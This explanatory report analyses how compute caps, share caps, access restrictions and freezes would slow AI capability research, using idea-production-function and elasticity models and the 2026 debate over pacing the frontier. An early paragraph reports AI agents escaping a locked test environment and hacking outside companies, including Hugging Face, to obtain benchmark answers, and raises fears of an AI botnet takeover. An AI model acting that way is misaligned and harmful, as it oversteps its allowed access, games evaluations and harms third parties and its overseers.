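# How compute caps and access restrictions change the speed of AI capability research

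## What would be slowed, and by what means?

Capability research is the experimental work that makes AI systems more able. It includes testing new methods, working on training data and training models, but not serving customers or pure safety work. The research needs computing power, skilled people, data and time, so those who want to slow it can try to limit any of these. In 2026 such proposals, previously made by outside critics, began to come from within the AI companies. Estimating how much a given limit would slow the research is harder than identifying what to limit.

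"Compute" means computing power used for AI. People measure it either as a total number of arithmetic operations, in FLOP (floating-point operations), or as the number of operations hardware can perform each second, in FLOP/s. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which draws on a database kept by the research nonprofit Epoch AI, defines a model's training compute as the total FLOP used in pretraining (the long first phase of learning) and later fine-tuning. The highest estimate is about 940 septillion operations, or 9.4 × 10²⁶, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. According to Our World in Data, the training compute of notable models has grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010.

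### How slowing became a live proposal

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces the growing support for a slowdown to a series of company disclosures. On 7 April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On 4 June, it reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code, and called for a globally coordinated way to pause. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark on which OpenAI was testing them.

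A week later more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reprints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the methods and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI research becomes automated. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They appealed to a government because competition makes companies and countries unwilling to slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, though only about 10% of Anthropic's staff and 3% of OpenAI's signed it on the first day, by a count that Mowshowitz quotes.

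In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons. First, he wrote, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Second, in the Hugging Face attack, a group of agents had pursued targets that nobody had set them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group that behaved no better could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, which Anthropic promised at once; common standards and limits among companies in democracies; and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian states. He thought a pause would have been pointless in 2023,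 when researchers could have learned little about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones available. He now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spend it on alignment (making systems do what their developers intend).

Other AI leaders quickly agreed. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Elon Musk said "Dario is right" and that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in a message that the company was considering slower development. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had already written that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the industry had shared safety standards.

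Not all the objections come from people who want AI to advance quickly. *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Huang, of the chip maker Nvidia, urged the industry to run as fast as it can, at a conference days after the essay. Axios reported two worries, that a slowdown in the United States alone would give China the lead and that roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the competing companies write the rules, especially when Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares. *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (The AI Daily Brief, 2026) records the complaint that the companies were using the letter to ask Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. Stopping together might cause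 them problems under competition law, and an article in Lawfare argues that uncertainty about antitrust already discourages cooperation on safety. Anthropic's share prospectus fits the complaint fairly well. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reads it as saying that the company will admit evaluators on its own but will pace its work only if the whole industry does.

Some critics think the plan is too weak. Amodei followed his essay on 30 November with a second one, on principles for legislation, in which he again called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) answered that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would require an international deal. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate from there.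 The two men differ over how much time safety work needs, but neither estimate helps a regulator who does not know how many months a particular limit would delay research. That delay depends on how the research is done.

### From a proposal to a training run

Suppose a researcher suspects that a stricter filter on web text would produce a better language model. She trains two small models, one on the filtered text and one on the original, and compares their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If the filter helps, her team repeats the comparison with larger models.

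Repeating experiments at larger scales takes a lot of compute and is hard to skip, because the value of an idea can change with scale. Epoch AI describes a comparison between the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and an older design, the LSTM. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result. At 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, it needed 26 times less. A team that stopped at the smaller scale would have underestimated the transformer's advantage by a factor of about four. Both scales are tiny compared with a modern training run.

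Ideas that survive go into experimental runs that prepare for the final training run. The industry often calls these "derisking runs", and Epoch AI counts them separately from the final run. The company commits to the final run, which produces the named model, only after the derisking runs. Along the way, it also generates synthetic training data and trains models it never releases.

Every step of AI research uses compute, along with labour, data and time. Researchers propose experiments and interpret the results, and AI agents, which use compute themselves, now do part of this work. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish how much of its research AI performs and how it allocates its compute. In one week of July 2026, AI-driven research used about 12% of the company's research and development compute and safety work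 about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including the simulated tasks on which models practise. Time is the hardest input to replace with money, because an experiment that depends on another's result has to wait for it, however many chips are available.

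### Where the compute goes

Companies seldom disclose how they divide their compute, so the best figures come from news reports and stock-market filings. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final training runs of released models. Two Chinese companies spent much less over one-year periods. MiniMax spent $141 million, with 22.6% going to final runs, and Z.ai spent $216 million, with 12.3% going to final runs. The estimates are very uncertain, especially for MiniMax, where a single video model makes up about 40% of the estimated training cost. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations performed than of the dollars spent, because failed jobs and debugging leave chips idle more often during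 experiments.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for research and development and half for inference, which means running finished models for users. If final training runs took the same share of research and development compute as in 2024, they used about 5% of the company's total. A rule that covers only final runs would therefore leave most research compute unrestricted. It may still have a large effect, because developers need the final run to turn the results of their experiments into a finished model.

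AI companies' compute is growing so fast that any fixed limit becomes more restrictive without a regulator changing it. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. Suppose a company would have quadrupled its compute every year, but a regulator holds it at today's level. After one year it has a quarter of the compute it would have had, and after two years a sixteenth.

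### Experiments, progress and dates

A compute cap or access restriction can greatly change one of three things while barely changing another: the number of experiments a company runs, the rate at which capability improves, and the date a given capability arrives. People who argue publicly about slowing AI tend to conflate the three.

Part of the improvement in AI comes from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with less compute. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. Much of this may come from better data, which the usual definition of algorithmic progress includes. In one breakdown of the advance from the LSTM to modern transformers, two innovations supplied most of an extrapolated efficiency gain of more than 20,000-fold, and both mattered more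 at larger scale. A company that loses half its experiments might therefore lose little progress if it drops the unpromising ones, or a lot if it can no longer run the large tests needed to see the value of such innovations.

How long a freeze on training compute would delay a capability depends on how fast efficiency improves. Researchers multiply training compute by the gain in efficiency to get "effective compute", the amount that the old methods would have needed for the same result. If training compute grows 4.3-fold a year and efficiency tenfold, effective compute grows 43-fold a year, and a capability that requires a thousand times today's level arrives in 22 months. If training compute is frozen and efficiency keeps improving at the same rate, the capability arrives in 36 months, a delay of 14. The same freeze causes a delay of nearly seven years if efficiency improves only twofold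 a year, and about six months if it improves fiftyfold. These figures probably underestimate the delay, because they assume that the freeze wouldn't slow efficiency gains, and the experiments behind those gains need compute too.

Advocates of pacing define it differently. Amodei means the rate of capability improvement. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it in terms of when AI systems above a specified capability level are created in a given jurisdiction. A six-month halt followed by work at the old speed would count as pacing under the second definition, but it wouldn't change the rate of improvement after the halt. The resulting delay may also be shorter than six months if unused chips and untried ideas accumulate during the halt (an "overhang").

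### Kinds of limit

The limits under discussion fall into three families.

| Family | Limit | What the rule fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Compute caps | Operations cap | Total operations in a training run or a period |
| | Hardware cap | AI chips an actor may own or use at one time |
| | Share cap | Percentage of a company's compute for capability research |
| Access restrictions | Chips | Who may buy or rent advanced AI chips |
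| | Models | Who may use a model or hold a copy of it |
| | Materials | Who may obtain physical supplies, as in biology |
| | Knowledge | What researchers may publish or share |
| Process constraints | Waiting period | Time before a new model may do AI research |
| | Approval | Permission before a run or experiment starts |
| | Capability limit | How able a model may become, or be when used for research |

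A hardware cap slows a large training run but lets a company finish it later, while a cap on the operations used in a run rules out any run above the limit. A million Nvidia H100 chips, working at 30% of their peak speed, would complete GPT-6 Astra's estimated training in about 37 days, and a quarter of a million would need five months. Hardware caps also affect companies unequally. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 give OpenAI the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI developer, 615,000. A uniform cap of one million would have removed more than two fifths of OpenAI's compute and none of SpaceXAI's.

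Share caps limit capability research to a percentage of a company's compute, so they scale with the company. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an illustration in which capability research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. Lifland and colleagues instead set minimums for other uses, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety work done in the open, which leaves at most 5% for anything else. Raising the custom
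minimum to 100% would pause capability research by leaving no compute for it.

Access restrictions apply to particular people or countries. In the summer of 2026, Nolan reported, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls. Losing access to a model can affect research because trailing developers learn from leading ones, for example through distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. An early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Lifland and colleagues use this to answer the objection about China. They argue that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse methods to steal. MiniMax, which Anthropic says extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude, spends a larger share on final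 training runs than OpenAI, as one would expect of a company that can skip experiments. Z.ai does not clearly fit the pattern, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

Process constraints limit how or when a company may use its chips, without taking any away. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies use a model for AI research only after a delay of some months, perhaps nine, from the end of its training. They would ultimately prefer a limit on risk, such as less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, judged by outside assessors, but they concede that such a subjective test leaves more room for government incompetence or malice.

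A reporting threshold differs from these limits, though it may use the same unit. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but may still train a larger model. An operations cap at 10²⁵ FLOP would have forbidden GPT-6 Astra, whose estimated training compute is about 94 times that figure.

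## How does a cut in compute change the speed of research?

The estimated 14-month delay from a freeze on training compute rests on the assumption that methods would keep improving tenfold a year. They probably would not if the limit also applied to research compute. Such a limit would slow them far more if it stopped a company's compute from growing than if it removed part of that compute once.

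### The idea production function

Economists describe the link between research effort and results with an "idea production function". Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, apply one to AI:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the quality of methods, measured as a multiplier on training compute. If A doubles, a developer gets the same result with half the operations. The left side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A rises, and ∝ means "is proportional to". E is research compute. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra research compute speeds up discovery. Doubling E doubles the speed if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5, as might happen if many of the extra experiments duplicated each other.

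The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth of A, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If β is 1, a developer whose methods are twice as good gets half the percentage improvement from the same experiments.

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to correct a fault in earlier models of economic growth, which in effect set β to zero. In those models, a constant number of researchers produces constant percentage growth, and a rising number produces ever faster growth. But the number of scientists in rich countries had risen several-fold since 1950, and productivity growth had not sped up. If β is above zero, research effort must keep rising just to hold growth steady. Jones measured effort in people, whereas Whitfill and colleagues measure it in compute alone because they assume compute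 is what limits AI research.

When research compute grows at a steady rate g, the growth rate of A settles at (λ/β)·g. At that rate, the extra compute exactly offsets the growing difficulty of new ideas. (These are continuous rates, so a company whose compute quadruples every year has a g of ln 4, or 1.39.)

The examples below assume that research compute quadruples every year, as Anthropic's spending on compute has recently done. They also assume that methods improve threefold a year, the figure that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives for training efficiency. That rate is slower than Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold but well within its range. The examples set β to 1, which makes λ about 0.79.

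### A one-off cut

Suppose a regulator orders a company to halve its research compute, which then resumes quadrupling every year from the lower level. At first the growth rate of A falls by a factor of 2^λ, so methods improve 1.9-fold a year instead of threefold. The pace then recovers, because research compute keeps growing and the ideas the company would otherwise have found by then are still available. The pace reaches 2.4-fold a year after one year and 2.9-fold after three.

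The company never makes up the lost ground. For a cut by a factor k, the lasting delay is

delay = ln k / g

With k = 2 and compute that quadruples yearly, this is ln 2 / ln 4, or half a year. The cut returns the company's compute to its level six months earlier, and from then on it follows the old path six months late. The company's methods eventually lag by six months too, because the experiments it ran before the cut soon become a small share of all the experiments it has run.

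The formula doesn't include λ or β, which is convenient because nobody knows either of them well. The cut leaves A lower than it would have been by a factor of k^(λ/β). A larger λ/β makes this loss bigger, but it also makes A grow faster, so the time needed to make up the loss stays the same.

Because the delay depends on the logarithm of the cut, long delays require very deep cuts. If a company's compute quadruples every year, cutting its research compute to a quarter delays it by one year, and cutting it to a sixteenth delays it by two. The same cut causes a longer delay when growth is slower. If compute triples every year, halving it causes a delay of nearly eight months. A share cap works roughly like a one-off cut, because the company's total compute can keep growing. Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a runaway acceleration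 of AI progress) by about a year.

The delay also builds up slowly. In the example, it is less than four months after one year and takes three years to reach nearly six months, so a regulator who lifted the rule after one year would not get the full half-year delay.

The results above concern methods, but capability also depends on training compute. If the regulator halves both experiment and training compute, capability also ends up six months late. If the company halves its experiment compute but keeps its training runs at their planned size, capability ends up just under three months late. Unlike the formula, this last figure depends on λ/β.

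### A frozen level

Now suppose that the regulator takes nothing away but forbids any further growth in research compute. Nothing then offsets the growing difficulty of new ideas. If methods were improving at a rate g₀ when the freeze began, their growth rate t years later is

g₀ / (1 + β·g₀·t)

The rate halves after 1/(β·g₀) years, or about eleven months in the example, and keeps falling but never reaches zero. A company under a freeze is at first better off than one whose compute a regulator has halved, but within a year it is worse off.

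| | No limit | Research compute halved once | Research compute frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly pace at the start | 3.0-fold | 1.9-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Yearly pace after one year | 3.0-fold | 2.4-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Yearly pace after two years | 3.0-fold | 2.8-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Yearly pace after three years | 3.0-fold | 2.9-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Total improvement in three years | 27-fold | 16-fold | 4.3-fold |
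| Delay after three years | none | 5.7 months | 20 months |

The delay from a freeze grows for as long as the freeze lasts, and its size depends heavily on β. In the example, a tenfold improvement in methods takes 2.1 years without a limit. Under a freeze, it takes 3.9 years if β is 0.5 and 8.2 years if β is 1.

Past trends are not enough to determine which value is right. As long as compute and methods both grow steadily, researchers can estimate only the ratio λ/β from the data. Whitfill and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, put this ratio at about 0.95 for OpenAI. At that ratio, if λ is between 0.5 and 1, β is also between roughly 0.5 and 1. Estimating the two exponents separately would require data from a period when research compute stopped growing or its growth rate changed sharply.

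If training compute is frozen and methods improve tenfold a year, a thousandfold gain in effective compute takes 36 months. If research compute is frozen as well, the same gain takes about 27 years with a β of 0.5 and more than four centuries with a β of 1. These figures shouldn't be read as forecasts, because they extrapolate a simple equation far beyond any data. But they show that freezing all of a company's compute is a much stronger measure than freezing only its training compute.

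Under a hardware cap at today's level, a company could still increase its research compute for a while by moving chips from serving customers to research. OpenAI used about half its compute for research and development in 2025, so it could roughly double its research compute this way. At a growth rate of fourfold a year, that doubling would take six months, after which OpenAI would have no chips left to serve customers.

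### A forecast for slower growth

A slowdown in compute growth falls between a one-off cut and a freeze, and it may happen without any regulator. Whitfill and colleagues studied this case in November 2025. They measured capability by the "time horizon", a metric that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced that March.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an AI agent's 50% time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty by human time, so an agent with a two-hour horizon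 may finish a two-hour task in far less than two hours. The agent's success rate can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The forecast starts from two observations: from 2019 to 2025 the time horizon grew at a constant rate, doubling about every seven months, and compute for research and development also grew at a constant rate. To these Whitfill and colleagues add three assumptions:

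- The time horizon depends only on effective compute (A times training compute).
- Methods improve according to the idea production function, with research compute as the only input.
- Research compute and training compute stay in constant proportion to each other.

The proof is short. Let ε be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. The horizon's growth rate is then ε times the sum of two growth rates, that of training compute and that of A. In the long run A grows at λ/β times the rate of research compute, and both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, so

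growth of time horizon = ε · (1 + λ/β) · growth of compute

If the time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, ε was constant over those years. It could change as models get larger, but if it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

This rule suits a gradual slowdown better than a freeze because it leaves out the adjustment period, which lasts only months when compute is growing quickly. For a freeze, it would predict that progress stops at once, whereas the full equation gives the slow decline in the table.

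Whitfill and colleagues used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to test whether ε is constant. Within each family, the developers used nearly the same methods and varied the amount of compute, so any change in time horizon should come from compute. Whitfill and colleagues fitted lines with one shared slope to the logarithms of compute and time horizon, using 30 data points that span about four orders of magnitude of compute. The shared slope accounted for most of the variation within each group, with an R² of 0.906 (1 would be a perfect fit).

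However, the points flattened out at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the ratio of data to model size, and therefore training efficiency, varied across the family. When the researchers replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could reach the same training loss, R² rose to 0.949. The slope of 0.454 means that ten times the training compute multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8.

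They do not consider this test decisive, and it is weaker than the R² suggests. They estimated most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks and measured the Llama horizons directly, but less carefully than METR usually does. More important, the test holds methods fixed, so it supports the link from effective compute to time horizon but does not test the more doubtful claim that research compute alone determines how fast methods improve.

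The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute, in which growth stays near its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. Under these projections, AI completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 as it would if the old trend continued. For the same tasks at 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens during the period of slow growth. If ε declines as models grow, as the flattening in the data may indicate, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability rises from two years to seven.

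### What has happened since

In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the slowdown starts in about 2028. The model therefore predicts that the time horizon keeps doubling about every seven months in 2026, but the actual time horizon grew much faster.

When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, it still estimated the long-run doubling time of AI time horizons at 196 days. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) calculated that the 2019–2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. When she wrote this in March, METR already estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), came out in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models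 including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

Doubling every seven months is 3.3-fold growth a year, and doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth. If the new pace held, AI would first be able to complete one-month tasks in the summer of 2027, about six years earlier than the forecast and two years earlier than the trend the forecast was meant to correct.

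Some of this may be measurement error. In METR's January task set, only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours had a measured human time, and METR estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty about human times through the whole calculation. A systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the calculation, and Whitfill and colleagues' rule uses only growth rates.

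Equal multiples of the time horizon are not equally hard to achieve, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This casts some doubt on the steady growth that the proof assumes, but it does not explain the gains of 2026, which came from tasks well above 30 minutes.

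The speed-up may also be limited to certain kinds of task. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures of capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can train models by trial and error. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. The "one-month tasks" in the forecast are therefore self-contained tasks with checkable answers, which are a good deal easier than a month of ordinary research work.

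Even with these doubts, growth in total compute does not explain the change. Up to 2025, OpenAI's research and development compute had grown at nearly the same rate as its time horizon. Under the proportional rule, the horizon's growth rate could double only if the growth rate of compute doubled too. Compute has recently grown an estimated threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, which is well short of that doubling even with some allowance for cheaper chips. The forecast's central claim, that slower growth in compute means slower progress, remains untested because growth in compute has not slowed. The evidence from 2026 instead casts doubt on the assumption that compute is the only input that matters.

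### Labour, and AI that does the research

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues accounted for human labour by replacing research compute with a Cobb-Douglas combination of compute and labour, E^(1−α) · L^α. In this formula, a 1% rise in compute increases the combined input by about (1−α)%, and a 1% rise in labour increases it by about α%. With a labour share α of about 0.67 and OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The correction is small because staff grows more slowly than compute.

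AI that does research changes this, because the labour it supplies can grow as fast as AI improves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the effect from inside the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities have advanced at about twice their earlier rate (confidence interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's research work probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

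If AI labour did cause the doubling, researchers must be working far more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that methods are only one source of progress, so they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. If labour and research compute matter equally, labour must have increased by the square of that speed-up, which is four to nine times. She raises the estimate to about ten times because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Her estimate is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report informally.

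Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of that acceleration is due to AI. He argues that faster researchers have more ideas to test, so Anthropic had good reason to expand its research compute in step with them. When he accounts for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to less than half. In his view, research compute still drives much of the progress, and the 2026 data conflict less with the compute-only equation than they first appear to.

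The dispute matters most for a freeze. Suppose AI does the research and its effective labour rises in proportion to A while its chips stay fixed. Better methods then make new ideas harder to find but also supply more labour to find them, so β in the freeze formula shrinks to β − λα. With the OpenAI figures, λ/β of 0.95 and α of 0.67, this removes nearly two thirds of β, reducing a β of 1 to 0.36. A tenfold improvement in methods would then take 3.3 years from the start of the freeze instead of 8.2, and after three years methods would be improving 1.65-fold a year instead of 1.3-fold.

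If AI labour rises faster than A, the effect is even stronger. If it rises as about the 1.6th power of A, the extra labour fully offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and a freeze no longer slows the improvement of methods. With a higher power, progress accelerates even on a fixed stock of chips, which researchers call a "software-only singularity". Whitfill and colleagues state that they assume this does not happen and that their model holds only until such a process begins.

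In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson thinks the evidence from Anthropic suggests that the world is somewhat closer to that point. A moderate gain in capability produced a large increase in research labour, and progress roughly doubled without running into a shortage of compute. He adds that the shortage could still appear later, and economists disagree about how easily labour can replace compute. A freeze that also covered training runs would have a further effect, because some methods help only in large runs. The equation leaves this out because it uses the same value of A at every scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson concludes that this dependence on scale works against a software-only acceleration, but probably not by much.

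## Can more researchers, human or AI, make up for missing compute?

A company that loses compute can try to replace it with labour. Extra researchers might choose experiments more carefully, stop the hopeless ones sooner and learn more from small models. The Cobb-Douglas formula used above assumes that enough labour can offset any loss of compute. In a more general formula, whether it can depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour replaces compute. Estimates of this elasticity for AI research range from about zero to 2.6.

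### The elasticity of substitution

The constant-elasticity production function combines research compute E and labour L into one quantity, research effort F:

F = [γ · E^ρ + (1 − γ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Research effort F replaces research compute in the idea production function, so more effort improves methods faster. The weight γ (gamma) sets how much compute matters relative to labour at the starting point, and the elasticity of substitution σ (sigma) sets how easily one can replace the other. If σ is 0, more of one is useless without more of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of compute caps effort no matter how much labour a company adds. If σ is 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and labour alone could in principle produce the research effort.

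Suppose a regulator cuts a company's research compute to a fifth. The two weights are equal, and effort before the cut was 1.

| Elasticity | Effort with the same labour | Effort with ten times the labour | Labour needed to restore the old effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | No amount is enough |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.39 | No amount is enough |
| 1 | 0.45 | 1.41 | 5 times |
| 2.58 | 0.54 | 3.72 | 2.2 times |

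If labour stays the same, the company keeps between a third and just over half of its research effort at any elasticity between 0.5 and 2.58. With a 10% cut in compute, the elasticity hardly matters over that range, because effort always falls by about 5%. It matters far more if labour can grow tenfold, which was unrealistic when labour meant people but is less so now that AI agents do research.

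The weights on labour and compute matter too, and they are also uncertain. Economists often estimate them from budgets, because a company that spends its money well spends on each input in proportion to what it contributes. Whitfill and colleagues' forecast gave labour a weight of 0.67. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up only about a third of the cost of training models. At an elasticity of 1, the fivefold cut in compute leaves effort at 0.59 with the first figure and 0.34 with the second. This difference is slightly larger than the difference in effort between elasticities of 0.5 and 2.58 in the table.

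### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how much compute and labour AI companies bought. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs buys more compute per employee. If compute per employee rises by 2% for every 1% fall in the relative price, σ is 2. They collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They estimated σ at 2.58, so compute and labour looked like strong substitutes.

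Whitfill and Wu then repeated the estimate with a different input, the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. This may be the input that matters, because researchers may need bigger experiments to learn anything useful about bigger models. They measured it by dividing research compute by training compute. The elasticity came out at −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make experiments and labour perfect complements.

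The two results differ because the two prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. The price of an operation fell steeply, and companies responded by buying far more compute per employee. But training runs grew so fast that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If labour could easily replace such experiments, companies should have shifted their spending toward staff, but they shifted it toward compute.

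Neither estimate of σ is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. Epoch AI's later figures for the same year suggest that research spending was closer to nine times training spending. Using the wrong ratio would not affect either estimate if the true ratio was constant, but a changing ratio would affect both. It could invalidate the second, because a constant ratio implies that the number of near-frontier experiments did not change in a decade. Assuming a constant ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, so the very close fit (an R² of 0.982) means little.

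The other data also have gaps. The headcounts mix researchers with product and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu cannot say which version is right. The first uses better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed greatly. Using the larger of their reported standard errors, the first estimate could range from about 1.3 to 3.9, and the second could be as high as about 0.7.

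The choice between the two versions also affects which rules would slow research. In the near-frontier version, a company that loses four fifths of its research compute but keeps its training runs at full size can run only a fifth as many near-frontier experiments, and hiring can't make up for it. If the regulator also shrinks the training runs by the same factor, the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Taken literally, the equation then predicts no slowdown in methods, although the models would be weaker because their training runs are smaller. That prediction is probably too strong, since methods that work at the new, smaller frontier may be worth less at larger scales. Still, even if compute and labour are complements, a compute cap won't necessarily work well.

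### The dispute over a compute bottleneck

Most of the debate about σ comes from people asking whether AI could improve itself explosively on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), which he calls a rough research note, sets out both sides.

Sceptics doubt that more researchers can make up for missing compute, because machine learning is experimental. Researchers find out what works by running experiments, and once they are making the best use of their chips, adding researchers only makes the wait for compute longer. New ideas also get harder to find, so progress on fixed compute slows down.

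Epoch AI analysed this using an elasticity of substitution between labour and capital of 0.7, economists' estimate for American manufacturing. If the two inputs have equal weights, an unlimited supply of perfect researchers could speed up progress in methods only about sixfold. Davidson was told that estimates from across the economy correspond to elasticities of roughly 0.45 to 0.87, which would cap progress at between about 2 and 100 times its present speed.

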